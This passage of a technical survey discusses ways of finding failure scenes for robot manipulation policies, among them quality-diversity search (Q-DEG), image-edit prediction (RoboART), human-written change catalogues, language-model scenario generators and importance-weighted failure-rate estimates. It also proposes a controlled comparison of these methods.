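6. If none of the eight scenes earns a positive score, CMA-ES starts again from the hardest scene in a randomly chosen occupied cell.

Two scenes that look different to a person may produce similar activations and land in the same cell. The grid therefore separates scenes by how the policy initially processes them, and nobody has to define kinds of scene in advance. However, compressing the activations to two numbers keeps only about half of their variation.

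The score in step 5 is

$$\hat{f} - t - d,$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the recorded failure rate, $t$ is a threshold for the cell, and $d$ is the size of the repair (the squared distance between the original and repaired values). Every threshold starts at 0. After each new scene, it moves a tenth of the way towards $\hat{f}$ if $\hat{f}$ is higher.

For example, suppose the policy fails in three of four rollouts with the lamp behind the bowl. If the cell is empty and the scene needed no repair, the scene scores 0.75 and the cell's threshold rises to 0.075. A second scene like it then scores 0.675. The twelfth scores 0.24, slightly less than the 0.25 that a scene with one failure in four would score in an empty cell, so by then CMA-ES gains more by searching elsewhere.

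No language model takes part in this search. The policies themselves contain language models, but CMA-ES proposes the scenes, and the instruction stays fixed.

### The comparison at 3,200 rollouts

Zhao and colleagues tested the policies π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, giving each method 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes at four rollouts each. One baseline sampled close to the default settings, another used CMA-ES to maximize failures without the archive, and a third sampled uniformly from the full valid range of every parameter. All searched for solvable failure scenes, in which the policy fails in one, two or three of the four rollouts.

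Uniform sampling found 0 such scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5, on average over three searches. The policies usually failed all four rollouts. π0.5 sometimes succeeded in about 22% of scenes from the same ranges, so many of the scenes in which π0-FAST always failed were probably solvable. Using a stronger policy as a reference would have kept them.

The other methods found hundreds of solvable failure scenes, although sampling near the defaults produced relatively few for the two stronger policies. CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG's scenes were more varied for every policy, as measured with a separate image-recognition network. Q-DEG also found the most failure scenes for π0.5, the hardest policy to make fail.

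These counts are less informative than they look because four rollouts give only a rough estimate of how often a policy fails in a scene. On LIBERO's ordinary tasks, OpenVLA-OFT fails in 3.8% of rollouts. If those failures were spread evenly, running it four times in each of 800 ordinary scenes would produce at least one failure in about 115 of them, four times as many as uniform sampling found. The search can also miss serious weaknesses. A policy that fails 90% of the time in a scene has a 66% chance of failing all four rollouts, and the search would then treat that scene as worthless.

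A retest gives a better picture. Zhao and colleagues set aside a fifth of the solvable failure scenes from each method and ran the original policy four more times in each. These are its failure rates:

| Policy | Sampling near defaults | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 71% | 72% | 45% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 44% | 54% | 53% |
| π0.5 | 23% | 45% | 62% |

Every scene in the retest had failed in at least a quarter of its trials when the search found it. For π0.5, the scenes near the defaults failed only 23% of the time in the retest, so some of the original failures must have been due to chance. Q-DEG found much harder scenes for π0.5, but its scenes for π0-FAST were the easiest of the three sets. An elaborate search has little advantage against a policy that already fails after small changes.

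### Retraining and the real robot

Solvable failure scenes are also useful for training, because each has at least one successful rollout for the policy to copy. Zhao and colleagues took the shortest successful rollout from each scene, added a tenth of the original demonstrations so that the policy would not forget its ordinary tasks, and trained each policy for another 10,000 steps. The table shows success rates averaged over the ordinary tasks and the three sets of retest scenes.

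| Source of the new training scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 52.2% | 61.4% | 67.2% |
| Sampling near defaults | 49.4% | 70.1% | 68.7% |
| Uniform sampling | – | – | 75.7% |
| CMA-ES | 45.5% | 64.8% | 79.1% |
| Q-DEG | 56.1% | 79.2% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG did best for all three policies. Its largest gain was for π0.5 on the kind of scene Q-DEG generates, where success rose from 38% to 82%. Success on the ordinary tasks, however, fell by 2 to 7 points. Each scene contributes one training example, and the methods supplied different numbers of scenes, so part of Q-DEG's lead may come from having more data.

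Uniform sampling found few scenes, but retraining π0.5 on them worked fairly well. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as comparable to sampling near the defaults, but its average is 7 points higher and 5 points below Q-DEG's. They did not retrain the other two policies on uniformly sampled scenes because the method had found too few for them. Broad randomization can therefore produce useful training scenes if the policy is good enough to succeed in some of them.

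For the real-robot test, the researchers trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each of two tasks, picking out a bowl at the centre of the table and picking out one next to a plate. Each method then used 832 simulated rollouts to search for failures, and the policy trained on the successful rollouts. The original policy received the same amount of extra training on its old demonstrations. On a real arm, each policy had 20 attempts per task. An attempt succeeded if the gripper closed in around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, even if it did not lift the bowl.

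The policy retrained with Q-DEG did best, while the others often moved to the same wrong place. In the second task, for example, the original policy frequently went to an empty area to the upper right of the bowl, which suggests that it had memorized a location. The test shows that the search can help transfer, but it doesn't show whether the simulated failure scenes would also cause failures on the real robot. Parashar and colleagues warn that some failures come from the simulator itself and others occur only in reality, so they use a few tests on the target system to correct the predictions of a system that is easier to test.

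Q-DEG can find only the failures that its 25 parameters can produce. When *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) covered a real table with a mirror, π0.5's success rate over four tasks fell from 77.5% to 27.5%. Q-DEG can change the colour of reflections, but it has no setting that turns the table into a mirror.

### Sharp thresholds

Some failures begin abruptly. *WorldFailBench* moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. In three of its examples, including the cup described earlier, success dropped from 100% to 0% between neighbouring steps:

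| Change | Success in every rollout | Failure in every rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cup moved sideways | 20 cm | 24 cm |
| Tray turned | 60° | 80° |
| Roller shrunk | to 0.6 of its size | to 0.4 of its size |

These are extreme cases, since the researchers selected for the benchmark pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. But they found nearly the same differences when they reran those pairs with new random seeds, so the drops were real. The tests cannot show whether the policy is at fault, because a cup 24 cm away may be harder for the arm to reach.

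Thresholds like these are difficult for any search that relies on failure rates. At 20 cm, nothing indicates that failure is close. At 24 cm, the policy never succeeds, so Q-DEG would record a failure rate of zero. Only positions between these two can produce the mixture of success and failure that Q-DEG looks for. If the cup can move up to 40 cm in either direction, those positions cover 4 cm out of 80, and a uniform draw lands there 5% of the time.

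A tester could instead scan each parameter from end to end. For the cup, the benchmark's 4 cm steps give 21 positions, which take 210 rollouts at 10 per position. Doing the same for 25 parameters would take 5,250 rollouts, more than each method had in the Q-DEG comparison, and would still miss failures that occur only when two parameters change together.

Learned video models, which predict what the camera would show after each action, are not yet a reliable shortcut. *WorldFailBench* tested seven of them on 60 pairs of conditions, and in 95% of the comparisons they predicted too small a change in success.

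### Rankings that depend on the strength of the changes

How far a test moves away from ordinary conditions can also decide which policy looks best. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LocoManiLab*, compared twelve policies for a simulated humanoid robot on 100 household tasks that the policies had trained on. The low level of variation changes textures and lighting. The middle level adds changes to the camera and to how materials reflect light, and the high level adds irrelevant objects, lens distortion and a different robot colour. These are the average success rates of the four strongest policies, with 2,000 rollouts behind each number:

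| Policy | No variation | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 80% | 81% | 72% | 55% |
| DM0.5 | 78% | 75% | 73% | 63% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 68% | 64% | 58% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 68% | 64% | 61% | 56% |

XR-1 leads at the low level, but DM0.5 is clearly ahead at the high level. GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 are tied at the low level and 16 points apart at the high level. Each level adds new kinds of change, so the results don't show whether stronger variation or a particular addition, such as the irrelevant objects, caused the reversal. If a buyer used a random test to choose between XR-1 and DM0.5, the result would depend on the ranges the test's designer had picked.

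## Finding failures by naming what might go wrong

The searches in the previous section treat a scene as a list of numbers. A tester can also start from a guess about what would make the policy fail, such as a low table or a lookalike bowl, and build a test for it. This takes four steps:

1. Describe the task and the policy. A person usually does this. For the bowl task, the description might include the instruction, the camera positions and the fact that every training table had the same height.
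2. Name a likely cause of failure. An engineer can do this from experience, or a language model can do it from the description.
3. Turn the name into a test. A person can arrange the scene by hand, a program can set the simulator's parameters, or an image generator can edit a photograph. A person or a second model then checks that the test shows the intended change and that the task is still possible.
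4. Find the outcome. A program either runs the policy in the scene or predicts from the edited image whether the policy would fail.

The second step depends most on meaning. In some prominent systems people still do it, even where models do much of the other work.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in two policies that grasp objects with a real robot arm. (Red teaming means trying to make a system fail before others rely on it.) Their method, RoboART, uses edited photographs instead of a simulator.

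The researchers chose twelve changes: red, green or blue light; a red, green or blue table surface; a black trash can, a white trash can, a laptop or a candle; a person close to the table; and a different table height. For each change, they wrote an instruction for the image generator Imagen 3, which made four edited versions of each photograph from the start of ordinary rollouts. The vision-language model Gemini Pro 1.5 then picked the version that best matched the instruction or rejected all four.

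To predict the outcome, a program shows each edited image to the policy and reads out the policy's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers $\phi(o)$. It compares this list with those for ordinary training images $o_i$:

$$d(o) = \min_i \left(1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o_i)\rVert}\right).$$

The distance is 0 if the policy represents the edited image the same way as some training image, and it grows as the two representations become less similar. In the experiments, the program averaged the distances to the 5 or 10 nearest training images. Both policies succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials, so the researchers set a distance threshold that about 35% of ordinary images exceed. The predicted success rate under a change is the share of edited images below the threshold. If 80 of 100 images with a different table height exceed it, the prediction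 is 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on the real robot, with at least 20 for each combination of policy and change. The predicted success rates were off by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other, and they ranked the changes in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. The second policy's errors seem too large to be explained by noise alone. The researchers consider an error of 0.19 to be roughly within the noise of 20 trials, which is true for a single change, but a perfect prediction would appear wrong by only about 0.09 on average over twelve changes.

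In the trials, moving the table up or down by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table hardly affected it. Majumdar and colleagues point out that one could plausibly have expected the opposite, because the training data contained objects in many positions on the table. The researchers had listed both changes, but they needed the trials to learn which one mattered. The same change can also affect policies differently. In the tests of Cui and colleagues, changes in table height did far more harm to X-VLA than to π0.5.

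The researchers then collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst: blue light, a blue table surface and the changed table height. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often under the other colours of light and table. The comparison was with the original policy, so it's unclear whether demonstrations from three randomly chosen conditions would have helped as much.

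RoboART can't detect a weakness that doesn't show in the first image, such as a bowl that is heavier than it looks. The edits are also imperfect. Changing the colour of the light leaves the shadows as they were, and the two cameras can show inconsistent versions of a new object. However, replacing the edited images with real photographs of the same changes did not reduce the errors, which were 0.20 and 0.21 with the photographs. This test used only about 20 photographs per change instead of 100, but it suggests that part of the error comes from the prediction method, since an unfamiliar image does not always lead to a failed grasp.

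### Lists written by people

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) runs policies in a simulator under 42 types of change, all from a catalogue that the researchers wrote. Of these, 22 are in place before the rollout begins, such as a tighter opening or an extra object that resembles the target. The other 20 happen during the rollout, such as the target moving while the arm is reaching for it or a camera cutting out. Over six rounds, the researchers checked all 1,648 combinations of task and change, watching more than 82 hours of video. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped to produce training demonstrations but did not write the catalogue.

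One of the most damaging changes was a timing fault in the robot's control, such as a fixed delay. π0.5 succeeded in 93% of ordinary rollouts and 93% with a reworded instruction, but in fewer than 1% with the timing fault. Two other models, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, still succeeded in 72% and 87% of rollouts with the fault, so the task remained possible. Someone picturing a kitchen would probably think of odd lighting or clutter long before a delay in the motor commands.

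Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, look for dangerous behaviour, such as picking up a knife, knocking over a wine bottle or putting a book on a hot stove. Their 135 scenes are based on LIBERO tasks. To build one, a trained annotator follows these steps:

1. Run a policy in the ordinary scene. A program marks where the robot's hand travels, where it closes and where it shakes.
2. Choose a dangerous behaviour and an object from a fixed library.
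3. Place the object in one of the marked regions and adjust it until the policy behaves dangerously.
4. Check with a reviewer that a safe way to complete the task still exists.

A numerical search then adapts the scene to each policy. After every rollout, it finds the point $x^*$ where the hand came closest to the object, or where the gripper closed nearest to it, and moves the object from its position $p_k$ towards that point:

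$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha\,\frac{x^* - p_k}{\lVert x^* - p_k\rVert}.$$

The step $\alpha$ is 1 cm, or less if the full step would make objects overlap. The search stops when the dangerous behaviour occurs, or after ten rounds.

By that measure, it succeeded in 65% of cases for OpenVLA and 95.5% for π0.5. But the search stops at the first success, so a policy gets several chances to go wrong. When Zhang and colleagues reran π0.5 once in each of the scenes adapted to it, the dangerous behaviour occurred 59% of the time, compared with 57% in the annotators' original scenes, so most of the effect was already there before the scenes were adapted. Across all pairs of models, moving the object raised the rate of dangerous behaviour by about 10 percentage points.

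Placing the object at random worked less well than placing it in the marked regions, while its orientation hardly mattered. The placement result supports using the robot's recorded path, which is numerical information. The experiment used the same objects throughout, so it does not show how much choosing a knife rather than a random object contributed.

Whether a rollout counts as a failure also depends on what the robot's behaviour means. In 64% of all its rollouts, π0.5 completed the task but behaved dangerously. A search guided by task success, like those in the previous section, would have counted these rollouts as successes. People's judgement of what is possible also needs checking. In one group of three scenes, where the danger was leaving an item such as a mug on a hot stove, none of the six models completed the task, so the claim that it could be done safely rests on the annotators'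 opinion.

### Lists written by language models

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses a language model small enough to run on a laptop for the second step. The model reads the safety requirements and descriptions of the robot and its surroundings, then writes a scenario as structured text with obstacle positions. A second language model criticises the draft. After a simulator runs the revised version, the first model uses the scores to write either a similar scenario or a deliberately different one.

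Hodge and colleagues report that this produced more edge cases and revealed more hazards than baseline ways of generating scenarios. The number of hazards is the more useful measure. The paper defines an edge case as a rare situation at the limits of the robot's intended conditions. A model asked for rare situations should produce more of them, and a robot may handle them well.

The language model also has two possible advantages over random sampling, general knowledge and access to the outcomes of earlier scenarios, and the result doesn't separate them. To measure what the knowledge adds, researchers would have to compare the model with a numerical search that receives the same scores and runs the same number of simulations. Kanwal and colleagues showed that learning from earlier results can beat random sampling without a language model.

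Two earlier comparisons are relevant, but they concern training and don't show how many new failures a language model would find per rollout. Yu and colleagues found that variation chosen from a diagnosed failure trained a better policy than broad variation did, and DrEureka's ranges outperformed random ones in a test of running speed.

*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) uses a language model to look for weaknesses only after a navigation agent has failed in some episodes. The model compares failed and successful episodes, all described with the same set of measurable quantities, and proposes what sets the failures apart. The system then tests each proposal. These guesses should be better than ones based only on a description of the task, but the method will still miss any cause that the quantities do not capture.

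In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine a model's suggestions with a numerical search to find small changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, receives four views of the object with numbered points on its surface. It proposes groups of points to pull or push, describes what each change would do, and ranks the groups by how plausible the new shape would be and how likely it is to cause a failure. A search similar to the cross-entropy method then sets how far to move the points.

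On a real robot, the deformed objects reduced success from 90% to as little as 22.5%. Further training on a deformed shape raised success on that shape to as much as 90%. GPT-4o chose poor points for some industrial parts, such as USB connectors, probably because its training data contained few of them, so a person picked the points for those parts.

The systems divide the work as follows:

| | Names the cause | Builds the test | Checks the test | Finds the outcome |
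|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | people | image generator | vision-language model | prediction from images |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | people | people and software | people | simulation |
| Zhang and colleagues | people | people, then numerical search | people | simulation |
| Hodge and colleagues | language model | language model | second language model | simulation |
| Goel and colleagues | vision-language model | numerical search | vision-language model, before the search | simulation |

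### What names can add

Choosing tests by meaning could help in at least five ways. Other methods can provide some of the same benefits, so a comparison has to assess each benefit separately.

| Possible benefit | Example in the bowl task | Another way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the settings that matter | vary the second bowl, not the colour of the ceiling | test each setting separately |
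| Sensible ranges | table heights found in real homes | measure real tables |
| Changes that belong together | low, warm light with long shadows | write rules by hand |
| Things that have no setting | a mirror on the table, a cat beside the plate | draw from a large library of objects |
| Tasks that still make sense | keep the second bowl away from the plate | repair scenes automatically, as Q-DEG does |

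Numerical search is worst at varying things that have no simulator setting. A person or a language model can name these things, and can also suggest tests that lie outside the usual idea of variation. In one demonstration, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* removed the object that the robot was supposed to pick up, and policies still went through the motions of grasping it. Success is impossible without the object, but the behaviour suggests that the policies were not responding to what was on the table.

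### What names can miss

People tend to name what they can see. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* has a long catalogue but deliberately leaves out mass, friction, stiffness and damping, so it would not test the wet bowl. RoboART would also miss it unless the water showed in the image. Language models learn from what people write and photograph, so they may well have a similar bias, although a prompt that lists the physical parameters could reduce it.

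Naming a possible cause of failure is also too imprecise to locate a sharp threshold, like the one for the cup in *WorldFailBench*. A language model that proposes a single distance might pick one at which the robot doesn't fail, and wrongly conclude that distance doesn't matter.

The third difficulty is that causes of failure can combine. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* has 42 changes, which form 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three, and it tests ten of each. In one pair, the robot's destination moved during the rollout and the robot had to recover from a disturbance. π0.5 succeeded in 77% of rollouts with the first change and 65% with the second. If the two changes caused failures independently, it should have succeeded in about 50% of rollouts with both, but it succeeded in only 23%.

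The paper's most dramatic example is less convincing. π0.5 succeeded in 70% of rollouts with a tighter opening and 92.5% with a new object colour. With both changes, it succeeded in 12.5%, and four other policies scored between 9 and 13%. A policy that always solved one of the eight test tasks and never solved the others would score exactly 12.5%. All five policies came close to that number, so the combined changes may have made the other seven tasks impossible. The six rounds of human checks would not have caught this, because they covered only the variants with a single change.

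### One failure with a name and one without

A calculation shows what a tester gains and loses by relying on names. Suppose the bowl policy has two weaknesses, each of which causes 0.2% of random rollouts to fail. One is triggered by low sun shining across the plate, and the other by the bowl standing on a small patch of the table where the robot's wrist reaches the end of its range.

A language model suggests low sun fairly often, and 4% of the rollouts in its scenes fail for that reason. It never suggests the patch of table, and its scenes leave the bowl near the usual position. These percentages are invented. With 500 rollouts, the chances of seeing each failure at least once are:

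| Source of the scenes | Low sun | Patch of table | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63% | 63% | 40% |
| Language model | over 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% language model, 10% random | over 99.9% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% random, 10% language model | 95% | 59% | 56% |

The language model needs only 74 rollouts for a 95% chance of finding the failure it can name, while random sampling needs 1,497. But further rollouts from the same model never reveal the other weakness, which it cannot name.

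A small share of random scenes only partly fixes this. If random scenes make up a tenth of the budget, the tester has 50 of them, too few to find a rare failure reliably. A small share of model-chosen scenes is much more useful. Using 50 of them raises the chance of finding the low-sun failure from 63% to 95% and lowers the chance of finding the other failure by only 4 percentage points.

The best mixture of random and model-chosen scenes depends on how good the model's suggestions are. If the failure rate in low sun were 0.4% instead of 4%, 50 model-chosen scenes would add little. A tester can adjust the mixture as results come in, as long as some scenes are always random.

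### Why the failures do not add up to a failure rate

In the example, 4% of the language model's rollouts fail, but the policy's failure rate under random sampling is 0.4%, the sum of the two weaknesses. The 4% mostly reflects how often the model chose low sun. To correct for this, a tester can weight each failure by how much more or less often its scene would occur under the distribution of interest:

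$$\hat{f} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(\xi_i)}{q(\xi_i)}\,F_i.$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of interest, $q$ is the one that produced the tests, and $F_i$ is 1 if rollout $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Low-sun failures are 20 times as common in the model's scenes as in random ones, so each one counts as 1/20. The tester expects 20 of these failures in 500 rollouts. Their weights add up to 1, so the estimated failure rate is 1/500, or 0.2%.

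This is only half of the true rate. The estimate leaves out the patch of table because $q$ is zero there, and no weight can make up for scenes that never occur. Adding random scenes makes the estimate correct on average. If they make up 10% of the tests, every scene has some chance of appearing and no weight can exceed 10. But about 90% of such test runs would include no failure on the patch and give an estimate of about 0.2%. Most of the others would include one, with a weight of 10, and give an estimate of about 2.2%.

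There is also a practical obstacle. Nobody knows the exact probability that a language model will propose a particular scene, so $q$ is hard to calculate. A simpler approach is to use the names as categories. The tester measures the failure rate within each category and multiplies it by how often that category occurs in the robot's real surroundings. Suppose that low sun shines on the plate 5% of the time and the policy then fails in 40% of rollouts, while it fails in 2% of rollouts at other times. The overall failure rate is

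$$0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 3.9\%.$$

The 5% has to come from observations of the kitchen, and the 2% from random tests under all other conditions, because these include the failures nobody has named.

### A fair comparison

To find out what meaning adds, researchers could test the same policies in the same simulator with six ways of choosing scenes, using the same number of rollouts for each.

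| Method | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Broad random sampling | the baseline |
| Numerical search | the value of feedback without language |
| Language model that sees no results | the value of general knowledge alone |
| The same model's scenes, with their values shuffled | the value of combining changes sensibly |
| Language model that sees every result | knowledge and feedback together |
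| Language model chooses the settings, numerical search chooses the values | the value of dividing the work |

The shuffled scenes use every table height, lamp position and bowl position that the model chose, but in random combinations. If they reveal as many failures as the originals, the model's advantage comes from picking good settings and ranges, not from combining them meaningfully. All six methods should also use the same object library, because otherwise a language model could find more failures simply by having more things to vary.

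To know in advance which failures there are to find, researchers could leave deliberate gaps in a policy's training, for example by leaving out all tables below a certain height or all bowls on one patch of the table. Some of the gaps, but not all, should have everyday names. The people who write the prompts should not know what the gaps are.

Every rollout has to count towards the budget, including those that check whether the task is possible in a scene. For each apparent failure, a policy trained without the gap could show that the task can be done, and repeated rollouts could rule out bad luck. The score should then be the number of different gaps found, so fifty failures in scenes with low sun would count as one.

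Researchers should also fix as much as possible before the test begins. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), a study of how policies perform under several changes at once, generated all its starting positions and changes before evaluating any policy, then used the same ones for every model. Methods that choose tests based on earlier results can't generate them all in advance, but researchers can still fix the prompts, the random seeds and the rule for stopping.

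A single search per method would prove little, because finding a rare failure is partly luck. Reliably distinguishing the 63% and 95% chances of finding a weakness in the example above takes about 25 independent searches per method. At 500 rollouts per search, that is 12,500 rollouts per method, which is feasible in simulation.

### Names for the settings, numbers for the boundary

The last method in the table follows the approach of Goel and colleagues, but varies whole scenes instead of shapes. Suppose a language model suggests a low table. A program runs the policy ten times at the normal height, where the policy succeeds, and ten times with the table 16 cm lower, where it fails. The program then runs the policy ten times at the midpoint, 8 cm, and keeps halving the interval that contains the change from success to failure. Testing four heights this way, including the 8 cm midpoint, locates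 the boundary to within 1 cm. The whole search takes 60 rollouts, while testing every centimetre would take 170.

Halving is reliable only if there is one boundary. If the policy fails at 6 cm, succeeds at 8 cm and fails again at 12 cm, the program may miss one of the failures. A few extra tests at random heights would help reveal such cases. The program should also use another policy or a reference controller to check that the arm can reach the lowest table.

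The same division of work makes combinations easier to search. If the language model names five promising settings, they form only ten pairs, compared with 300 for the 25 parameters that Zhao and colleagues vary. CMA-ES could then search each of the ten pairs separately.

*RoboMD* (2024) searches for failures without relying on a fixed list of names. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy to choose changes that make the robot fail. This policy searches a continuous space of vision-language representations, in which changes with similar meanings should lie close together, so it can also explore points between the listed changes, such as a shade of light that nobody has described. But a difference that barely affects images or text, such as a slightly heavier bowl, may be hard to detect in this space either, so some of the budget would still have to go to random draws of the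 physical parameters.
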